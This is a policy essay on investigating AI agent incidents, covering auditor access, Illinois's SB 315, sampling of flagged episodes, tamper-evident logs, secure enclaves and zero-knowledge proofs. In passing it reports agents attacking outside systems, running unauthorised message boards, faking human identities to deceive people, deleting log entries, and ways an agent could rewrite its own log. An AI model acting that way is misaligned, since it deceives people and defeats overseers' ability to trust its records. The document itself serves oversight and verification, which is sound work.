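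*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a regime modelled on those for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could test the model extensively, examine some of its internal workings and require every relevant developer to make improvements. It would have much more power than the Board. The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would need to be extended to cover failures in internal testing.

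Evidence about AI agents is also easier to lose than evidence in a nuclear plant, where a faulty valve will probably still be there next month. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on an attack against an AI agent should contain. Their list includes the agent's memory, tool use and degree of autonomy. The paper notes that EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer. If an inspector's clearance took eight months, the developer could lawfully have deleted the logs by then. The law should let an inspectorate order a developer to preserve evidence before anyone with a clearance is ready to read it.

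Managed access would suit some questions about AI better than others. An inspector could ask whether any agent contacted a particular server between two dates and receive only a yes or no, like the limited chemical test. Random selection works for common failures. If one session in 100 contains the problem, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the problem occurs in one session in 10,000, the chance is only 3%, so inspectors looking for a rare failure need to search all the logs. To explain why an agent misbehaved, they may have to study how the developer trained it, which is what the developer most wants to keep secret. Someone has to look at the secret information itself unless inspectors can use cryptographic methods like those researchers have proposed for checking warheads.

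An AI inspector needs both a clearance and expertise in machine learning, and few people have both. Clearances are not rare, since about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in 2019. But many machine-learning researchers in the United States are not citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 only 37% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States, while 38% had taken it in China. Some have since become citizens, but foreign relatives can still slow an investigation. The government would also have to compete with the salaries paid by the companies it wanted to inspect. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that staff losses had reduced oversight even in the nuclear field, where the government has recruited specialists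 for decades.

METR's review of the Hugging Face breach took three people six days, or 18 person-days. Ten cleared specialists, each working 220 days a year, could complete about 120 such reviews annually. That might be enough for the serious cases, but not for the tens of thousands of events that companies and researchers were sorting through in September. AI agents could speed up the reading, as they did for METR, but agents reading classified logs would have to run on approved computers, where the only suitable model might come from the developer under investigation.

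Mixed teams would ease the shortage. Since 2024, nuclear weapons specialists from the Energy Department have tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting, so no machine-learning engineer had to learn weapons design. An incident team could divide its work similarly. A specialist without a clearance could write the search tools and test them on invented logs, and a cleared colleague could then run them on the real ones. In the case of the air force's ordering agent, the specialist could help find the deleted entries without learning which parts the agent had ordered.

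## Outside auditors with access to AI companies' secrets

An outside auditor is a private or non-profit reviewer who gets access to a company's confidential material under a contract or a statute. Most known AI incidents happened in companies' own tests, where the secrets are commercial, so an auditor can usually start work without a security clearance. METR's reviewers arrived at OpenAI eight days after the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, whereas a Top Secret clearance can take many months. But the company usually decides what the auditor sees and how much of it the public may read.

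### Kinds of access

An auditor's access can range from what any customer has to what the company's own researchers have. The table shows how much each kind of access helps in testing the four claims in an incident report.

| Access | The event happened as described | Nothing material is missing | The stated cause is right | The repair works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Shows only that the model can behave this way | No help | Weak clues | Partly, by trying to trigger the failure again |
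| Version without safeguards | Shows how readily the model behaves this way | No help | Partly, by separating the model's tendencies from gaps in the safeguards | Shows how much depends on the safeguards |
| Internal logs | Best evidence | Partly, if the auditor can run searches | Partly | Partly, through alarms since the repair |
| Weights | Little help | No help | Best evidence about the model | Good evidence, by comparing the model before and after retraining |
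| Staff interviews | Support or contradict the logs | Give leads | Best evidence about human decisions | Show whether staff use the repair |

An auditor who fails to reproduce an incident through the public interface has learned little, because the public version may have safeguards that the tested version lacked. Developers can give auditors a version without those safeguards, which answers requests the public version would refuse.

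Access to a model's weights lets an auditor rerun an incident with one thing changed. For example, if agents attacked while working on an impossible task, the auditor can give them one that is clearly possible. If they still attack, the impossible task cannot be the whole cause. The auditor can also retrain the model or study its internal activity, all on the company's machines and without taking a copy.

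Interviews can reveal events that an auditor would not have known to look for. When METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, several said the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May, which the transcripts from July could not have shown.

### Government testers

The American and British governments each have an institute that tests frontier models by agreement with the developers. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year, it worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) to test one model from each company before release.

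The institutes have been most useful for checking safeguards. OpenAI reported that in 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It also gave the British institute prototypes of new safeguards, its safety monitor's reasoning, and versions of its models that lacked some safeguards. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

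This is good evidence about whether a repair works, and the institutes do not depend on the companies for income. But they were testing what a model might do rather than investigating a past incident, and a voluntary agreement gives them no right to demand logs.

Testers can also cause incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a security evaluation at AISI in which agents created false human identities and used them to deceive people. AISI published its own report on the episode. METR (2026) searched its evaluations for similar behaviour and said in August that it had no evidence so far of agents hacking outsiders. A reporting rule that covered only developers would miss incidents caused by testers, even though the model involved may be unreleased.

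### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has published the fullest record of private auditing. Much of its work concerns risk reports, in which a developer argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Checking a risk report is like checking an incident report because in both cases the reviewer compares a company's public claims with private evidence.

In October 2025, Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version of a report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Anthropic also provided written answers, interviews with employees and a draft critique by one of its own teams. The critique was particularly useful because it let METR see what the company's own staff had objected to. METR judged that the redactions in the public version were justified on balance. In March 2026, it assessed the redactions in a later report on four criteria, including their scope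 and whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons (METR, 2026).

Reviewers and companies have sometimes disagreed. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review, an updated review, and an account of the differences. If METR had published only the updated review, readers might have thought the two had agreed all along.

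The terms of access have varied widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single company document. METR had the deepest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks.

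| Review in 2026 | What the reviewers saw | What the company could do to the text | What the reviewers said about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developers | Their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, and private information about use and monitoring | Redact its own information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report | Nothing important removed, except where noted |
| Hugging Face breach | About 1,300 transcripts; nine researchers interviewed | Redact | Nothing important removed, except where noted |
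| One section of Anthropic's risk report | The internal risk report | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data; about 15 interviews | Redact, though METR could disclose that it had | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic had the most power over the third review and removed nothing from it. The fourth review was based on much better access, but readers can check less of it. This is partly unavoidable, because an auditor who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness.

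An auditor can compare a document's private and public versions even when the evidence stays secret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one such comparison. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate slightly under two and suspected that this was too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

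The public sentence left out how close the estimate was to the threshold, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers without the private version would have had little reason to suspect this.

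On 27 November, the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in the November assessment. On 4 December, Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

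White gives a fair reason for not publishing the evidence, and a parliamentary committee may be a risky place to keep it. But that is a much weaker reason for letting only one auditor read the evidence. The UK institute already works with Anthropic on the security of its models. If its staff read the same evidence and reached their own conclusion before seeing METR's, the committee would get a second opinion without competitors learning anything.

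### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York require no audits.

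Each year, the developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the Illinois law and assess the internal controls meant to ensure it. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The independence rules bar the auditor from having any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, which may not depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs. The law also sets rules for keeping and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

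The auditor has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", in the words of Latham & Watkins. This is narrower than deciding whether the developer's models are safe. A company must follow its published safety framework, but it writes that framework itself, so a company that promises little may find the audit easier to pass.

The audit could still help a good deal to verify the claim that nothing material is missing. SB 315 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so an auditor checking compliance has a reason to search the logs for any that went unreported. That search would probably not cover near misses or internal failures below the legal threshold. An auditor who visits once a year may also be reading about a model that the company has already replaced.

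It is unclear which auditing standards the law will require in practice. Accountants developed theirs over generations, while METR described its four-company exercise in early 2026 as having "no established template". If the first auditors have to write their own checklist, developers could influence it.

### Auditors inside the company

In a September 2026 paper, 22 authors asked governments to consider placing auditors inside AI laboratories. The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to host evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to doing this without waiting for others.

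On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees workspace and company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six can use internal tools, although the company may require them to remove some sensitive findings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, along with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. Amodei adds that a White House accord calls for similar steps across the industry.

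Embedded auditors can notice things they did not know to ask for. They hear about an unusual alert at lunch, and they learn which reports normally arrive on Mondays, so they can tell when one stops. After an incident, they would also need less time to learn how the company stores its records. METR planned to spend two days at OpenAI but had to return twice, partly because the first set of transcripts had gaps.

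GovAI wants the law to require an outside investigation after a serious event, instead of leaving it to the company to invite one. It also wants companies to plan repairs and someone to check later that they have made them. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but European rules do not require an outside investigation either. The Decoder reports that METR similarly wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The researchers would examine what drove the agents' behaviour and how training and deployment had produced it.

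A compulsory investigation would address the main weakness of METR's review of OpenAI, which was that the company chose the dates and excluded its own response and repairs. But if the developer decides which events are serious enough to investigate, it can avoid an investigation by giving an event a low score. A rule based on facts would be harder to avoid, such as one requiring an investigation whenever an agent enters another organisation's systems without permission or gains administrator access to the developer's own.

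### How many episodes to check

A large developer's monitoring system may flag thousands of episodes of suspicious agent behaviour. Staff or other AI models then mark most of them as harmless. An auditor cannot reread them all, but can check whether the labels are right in a random sample.

Take 10,000 flagged episodes, of which the company has wrongly marked 50 as harmless. Each random draw has a 0.5% chance of picking one of the 50, so the chance of finding at least one in n draws is about

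1 − (1 − 50/10,000)ⁿ

For a sample of 100 episodes, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. It rises to about 90% for 460 episodes and 95% for 598. At half an hour per episode, checking 460 would take one person 230 hours, or nearly six weeks. A team could easily manage that, although the longest transcripts from the Hugging Face breach would take far more than half an hour each.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every mistake. If the auditor spots only 70% of them, reaching 90% takes about 657 episodes instead of 460. A clean sample is also weak evidence about very rare errors. If the company had mislabelled only five episodes, a check of 460 would have about a 21% chance of finding at least one, and those five might be the worst. It makes sense to read every episode in the most dangerous categories, such as those in which an agent reached an outside system, and to sample the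 rest.

The calculation fails if the company controls the list of episodes. The table shows what happens when the company removes some of the 50 episodes before the auditor draws the sample.

| What the company does | Wrongly marked episodes left | Chance of finding one in 100 | Chance of finding one in 460 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over the full list | 50 of 10,000 | 39% | 90% |
| Deletes 40 of them | 10 of 9,960 | 10% | 37% |
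| Deletes all 50 | 0 of 9,950 | 0% | 0% |

The last row would look like a perfect result. The same thing happens if the company hands over the full list but picks the 460 episodes itself. A larger sample doesn't help in either case, because it only gives a more precise estimate for the wrong set of episodes.

To prevent this, the monitoring system could give each episode a serial number when it first flags it, so that deleting one leaves a gap in the numbering. The company should hand over the complete list before the auditor chooses any random numbers. The auditor can then compare the list with a separate record, as METR did when it traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts.

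To check for deleted records, an auditor could also run 20 staged failures through the monitoring system without telling the staff who sort the results. If someone were deleting one harmful episode in ten, the chance that at least one of the 20 would disappear is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. This works only if the staff cannot tell staged failures from real ones.

None of these measures covers episodes that the monitoring system never flagged. A sample of flagged episodes would have missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, for example, until somebody read the relevant records. Auditors therefore need a second sample, drawn from all agent activity, even though most of it will be routine.

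### Payment, silence and leaks

An auditor who depends on the audited company has a reason to report favourably on it. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a randomised trial published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a system that assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they visited reduced their pollution.

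SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result, but developers still choose their auditor and can switch to a different one the next year. Illinois could copy more of the Gujarat design by collecting a levy from developers, assigning auditors itself at random and paying a second team to repeat some checks. This would be harder with AI companies than with factories, because very few organisations have the skills to audit them. Random assignment offers less protection when there are only three auditors to choose from and all three hope to work with every developer.

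METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it needs the goodwill of the companies it assesses. In the four-company exercise, it contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and is unusually open about these choices, but a reviewer with a legal right of access would have had less need to make them.

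Placing auditors inside the company may increase the pressure to soften their findings, since people find it hard to write harshly about colleagues they eat with. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight. Rotating staff every six months or so would help, but the auditors would lose some of the familiarity that makes them useful.

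Critics also worry about who designs the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. These objections are good reasons for a public body to choose the auditors and set the terms, but not to do without auditors, since that would leave the companies with even more control over what the public learns.

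Confidentiality terms can hide the existence of a problem as well as its details. In the four-company exercise, any participant could leave without explanation before it had approved the release of its private information. Readers know that four companies finished, but cannot tell whether any others started and withdrew. A veto has the same effect, because the public never sees a review that a company has blocked.

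Under American securities law, a listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the former auditor. The former auditor then states whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI developer could likewise announce each audit when it begins and report if it ends early. The audit contract should also let the auditor warn a regulator about an imminent danger without asking the company first.

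METR's November assessment partly addresses the problem of redactions by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust. A third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could improve on this by reading disputed passages and deciding whether publishing them would help a competitor.

Companies reasonably worry that an auditor holding several rivals' secrets will attract thieves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both events as near misses and spent more on security. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels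 of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Working on the company's premises and equipment reduces the risk of a leak further, because the logs never leave. But it lets the company see what the auditors search for and when, much as the CIA could when Senate staff had to read its records on computers the agency supplied. The auditors could keep their notes and drafts on their own machines, and the contract could forbid the company from inspecting their searches except after a suspected leak.

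## Checking evidence without revealing it

An auditor reading a developer's logs needs some assurance that nobody has edited them since they were recorded. Cryptography can provide this with little computation, and some newer methods let an outsider check a fact about the logs or the model without seeing either. All of these methods rely on an existing record, and none can correct what was false or missing when that record was made.

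### Fixing a record

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. The SHA-256 hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop to the end of the sentence changes the start of the hash to ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

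A developer could publish the hash of an incident log on the day it discovers the incident. If a judge or a cleared inspector sees the log a year later, they can recalculate the hash and confirm that the log hasn't changed. But a plain hash can reveal what a short record says. If an entry must be either "alarm sounded" or "no alarm", anyone can hash both phrases and see which one matches.

To commit to a record, the developer adds a long random number to it before hashing it, and keeps the number secret until showing the record. *ZKBoost*, a paper on verifiable training, describes a commitment as binding the person who makes it to a specific value while keeping that value hidden.

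A developer could abuse commitments in two ways. It could commit to five different accounts of an incident and later open only the most flattering one, so outsiders need a rule such as one commitment per day, published in a fixed place. It could also delete the log, which can't be reconstructed from the 32-byte commitment. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI training, assumes that the provider keeps the evidence available, but in practice someone would have to enforce this.

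A chained log fixes the order of events as well as their contents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, each new entry works like this:

1. The system gives the entry the next sequence number.
2. It calculates a hash from that number, the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.
3. It stores this hash, which then goes into the calculation for the following entry.

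If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches, and a checker can find the first mismatch. A deleted entry leaves a gap in the numbering. In the invented case of the air force's ordering agent, the forty deleted orders would have left forty gaps.

However, an agent with full control of the log could renumber the entries and recalculate every hash. The operator therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somewhere the agent cannot reach. If the operator does this every hour, the agent can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without creating a mismatch with the saved hashes.

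The system can also erase an old entry's contents but keep its hash, so the chain still passes the check. An agency could use the same method to remove classified contents from a copy of a log, and readers would still see that an entry had been there.

### One entry out of a million

An outsider needs every entry or its hash to check a simple hash chain, but can check a single entry in a Merkle tree with very little extra data.

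Suppose a developer has a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries. It hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, after 20 rounds in all. The developer publishes this last hash, called the root.

To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the developer provides the entry and the 20 hashes needed to recompute the root. The checker combines them in 20 steps and compares the result with the published root. The hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, and doubling the length of the log would add only 32 bytes. Each entry must also be hashed with its own random number, because otherwise a reader could guess a neighbouring entry's contents and check the guess against its hash.

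In the spare-parts case, the developer could show the supplier the entry for one false order and prove that it came from the published record, while keeping the other 1,048,575 entries hidden. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a logging system for AI agents that encrypts events by default and can disclose them individually in this way.

These ideas are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. From 1995, their company published a hash every week in the classified ads of *The New York Times*, so anyone altering the record later would also have had to alter the newspapers.

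The largest modern example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. As *Right to History* (2026) explains, these logs can also prove that a newer version of a log contains everything in the older one. Without this proof, a developer could show one version of its incident log to an auditor and another to a regulator.

### Secure hardware

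An inspector may want to search an entire log for one server address, or test whether a repaired model still attacks, when the developer will not hand over the log or the model.

One solution is an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The hardware also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign a statement of exactly what software is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype for testing AI models this way:

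1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test.
2. The enclave starts and provides a signed statement of its software, which the developer and the auditor both check.
3. The developer uploads the model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted so that neither can see the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only an overall result.
5. A public log receives the result, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test.

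The team tried this with three standard tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion parameters. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), so they had to use a compressed copy, which produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. Each 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. The team expected GPUs with their own secure mode to reduce the difference to about five times. The compressed copy also scored 51.4% on a knowledge test where the original scored 58.9%, so the team was auditing a slightly different model from the one a customer would use.

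Later tests have come closer to real conditions. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the non-profit OpenMined describes a pilot it ran on Nvidia H100 GPUs with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own. In 2026 Google allowed a test of a proprietary model, using unpublished questions from Singapore's AI safety institute and MLCommons, an industry consortium. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the test as the first of its kind.

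An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into enclaves. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would make a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because a thief would need to break into only one of the enclaves.

A Lawfare article points out that programs have an advantage over human inspectors, who remember whatever they see. Both sides can read a program in advance and confirm that it keeps nothing it doesn't need. This helps in a routine test but can be a drawback in an investigation. An enclave limited to OpenAI's first search for transcripts would have returned an answer with no sign of the gaps that METR noticed.

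### Inspecting a warhead without looking at it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015). Some zero-knowledge proofs can be done without a computer.

Suppose two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads. An inspector must check that each object to be dismantled is a real warhead, but its design is among the host country's most closely guarded secrets. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, an electronic box that measures the object and displays only "yes" or "no". The inspector has to worry that the host rigged the box to display "yes", and the host has to worry that the box secretly stores the measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*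 that such barriers make inspection equipment complicated and hard to certify.

Their alternative, which they published in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), avoids recording the secret at all. It compares the object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. Neutrons pass through each one and leave tiny bubbles in a bank of detectors, more where the object lets more neutrons through. The procedure has four steps:

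1. In secret, the host preloads two banks of detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead. If that warhead would add 1,800 bubbles at some point and the agreed total is 5,000, the host puts in 3,200.
2. The inspector chooses at random which bank to use on the reference warhead and which on the test object.
3. Neutrons pass through both objects.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects match, both banks show about 5,000 everywhere, which reveals nothing about the design.

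A host with a fake warhead could preload one bank to suit the fake, but it would have to guess which bank the inspector would use on the fake. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so the chance of guessing right in all five of five rounds is 1 in 32, and the inspector would have about a 97% chance of catching the fake. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give 95% in their slides. A wrong guess also leaves part of an image on the detectors, so the host risks exposing the secret it wanted to protect.

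The original results came from computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) later reported an experiment that confirmed real objects matched without revealing their shape or composition. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), an MIT team proposed another method, which scrambles the measurement physically, without electronics or software.

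The comparison is reliable only if the reference warhead is real. If the host supplies a fake reference and identical fakes to test, every fake will pass. Inspectors might reduce this risk by choosing the reference at random from deployed missiles, where a country has good reason to keep real weapons. The mathematics cannot establish that the reference is real, and the same problem arises with a developer's log.

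### Proofs about AI models

Digital zero-knowledge proofs also combine a commitment with a random choice. The developer commits to the data and steps of a calculation, then answers unpredictable questions, usually generated from a hash, that test whether the steps are consistent with each other. A false calculation has an extremely small chance of passing.

The most practical current use is proving which model produced an answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype for this. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that covers longer answers.

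| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
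| Time to check | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | The whole answer |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No; about 20,000 proofs would reveal them |

Progress has been fast. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Sable's proof of a 4,096-token answer costs about 6.4 cents, which is affordable for a disputed transcript but not for everything a company's models write. Another difficulty is that Anthropic does not promise that FlashProve's paper, computer-checked protocol and running code match exactly (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

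After an incident, such a proof could show that a committed model wrote the commands in a transcript, given everything that came before them. This would prevent the developer from substituting a milder transcript. But the proof does not verify the inputs, so it would not establish that a web page the agent supposedly read ever existed.

The developer also has to prepare before the incident. AI models normally use arithmetic whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how many requests run together, so a later rerun may produce different words. Both systems avoid this by running their proofs on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3% of the time. A company that was running the ordinary version when an agent misbehaved could not later produce an exact proof of what that agent wrote.

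Checks that need less computation give weaker assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to commit to the model's internal calculations, then opens only one path through them for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof of the same model. Spot checks like this should catch a provider that has swapped in a completely different model, but they could miss a small, local change.

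Training is much harder to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that, for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives estimates for complete models, but only by adding up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are more optimistic about frontier models and point out that rules on training currently rely on self-reporting. According to a funding proposal from the same project, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, the most likely failure is that the secure methods will cost too much and the affordable ones will be open to attack. It would be unwise to make an incident law depend on proofs of training.

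A developer can also use proofs to answer questions about hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and model weights, and auditors later choose questions and receive answers with proofs. The same approach could work for a log. An inspector would receive only a yes, a no or a number, with proof that the answer is correct for the committed log.

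### Which claims the tools support

| Tool | The event happened as described | Nothing material is missing | The stated cause is right | The repair works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment or chained log | The record has not changed since a known date | Exposes later deletions | Only preserves the evidence | Shows which safeguards the developer had recorded, and when |
| Merkle tree | An entry belongs to the fixed record | No help | No help | No help |
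| Secure hardware | A search of the hidden logs finds the event | Counts similar events in the logs supplied | Partly, by rerunning the model with one thing changed | Runs a secret test on the repaired model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The model wrote this text after this input | Counts similar events in the committed log | No help with human decisions, little with the model's | Shows that the tested model is the one in use |

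Secure hardware is probably most valuable for checking repairs. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass. An enclave hides the questions from the developer, so outsiders can reuse the test after the next repair. A proof of which model is in use would then confirm that customers get the repaired version.

These tools help least with checking the stated cause of an incident. Reviewers worked out why OpenAI's agents kept attacking by reading the agents' reasoning and comparing explanations. Commitments could have assured the reviewers that the transcripts were unaltered, and an enclave could have run an experiment they designed, but they would still have had to come up with the explanation themselves.

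### Second logs, gaps and copies

A protected log can still be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal, because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no improvement to an agent's own log can reveal what the agent left out. Suppose an agent sends two emails in a month, both with a person's approval. If it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it, the log is the same as if the third email had never been sent. Nobody who reads only the log can tell which happened, however many signatures and hashes protect it. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a chained log kept by an agent's own software caught none of 28 planted omissions and false entries, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28.

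Zhao proposes a second log, kept by a named writer that neither the agent nor its operators control, such as the mail server that every email must pass through. Checking each log against the other can expose false entries as well as omissions. But someone has to compare them, and in the case of the false police tip in Philadelphia, nobody did so for ten weeks.

A second log can be useful even if it is incomplete. Suppose an outside party keeps copies of a random tenth of an agent's outgoing requests, and the developer doesn't know which ones. If the developer hides forty requests, the chance that the outside party copied none of them is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If the developer hides only one, the chance is 90%.

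Detecting gaps is cheaper because it doesn't require a second copy of the contents. Besides numbering its entries, a logging system can write one every minute even when nothing happens, so that any interruption is visible. An auditor can also compare totals. If a data centre's meters record 1,000 hours of GPU use and the logs account for only 900, the developer has to explain the other 100. This comparison would reveal large-scale unlogged work but miss a short session. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests that purpose-built verification hardware for data centres could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Such hardware could provide more reliable totals.

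Cloud providers are well placed to keep copies, since many developers already rent computers from them. A provider can offer storage where files can't be changed until a set date, and its own records show when each machine ran and which addresses it contacted. Encryption hides most of what the machine sent, so these records are more useful for checking the first two claims than for identifying the cause.

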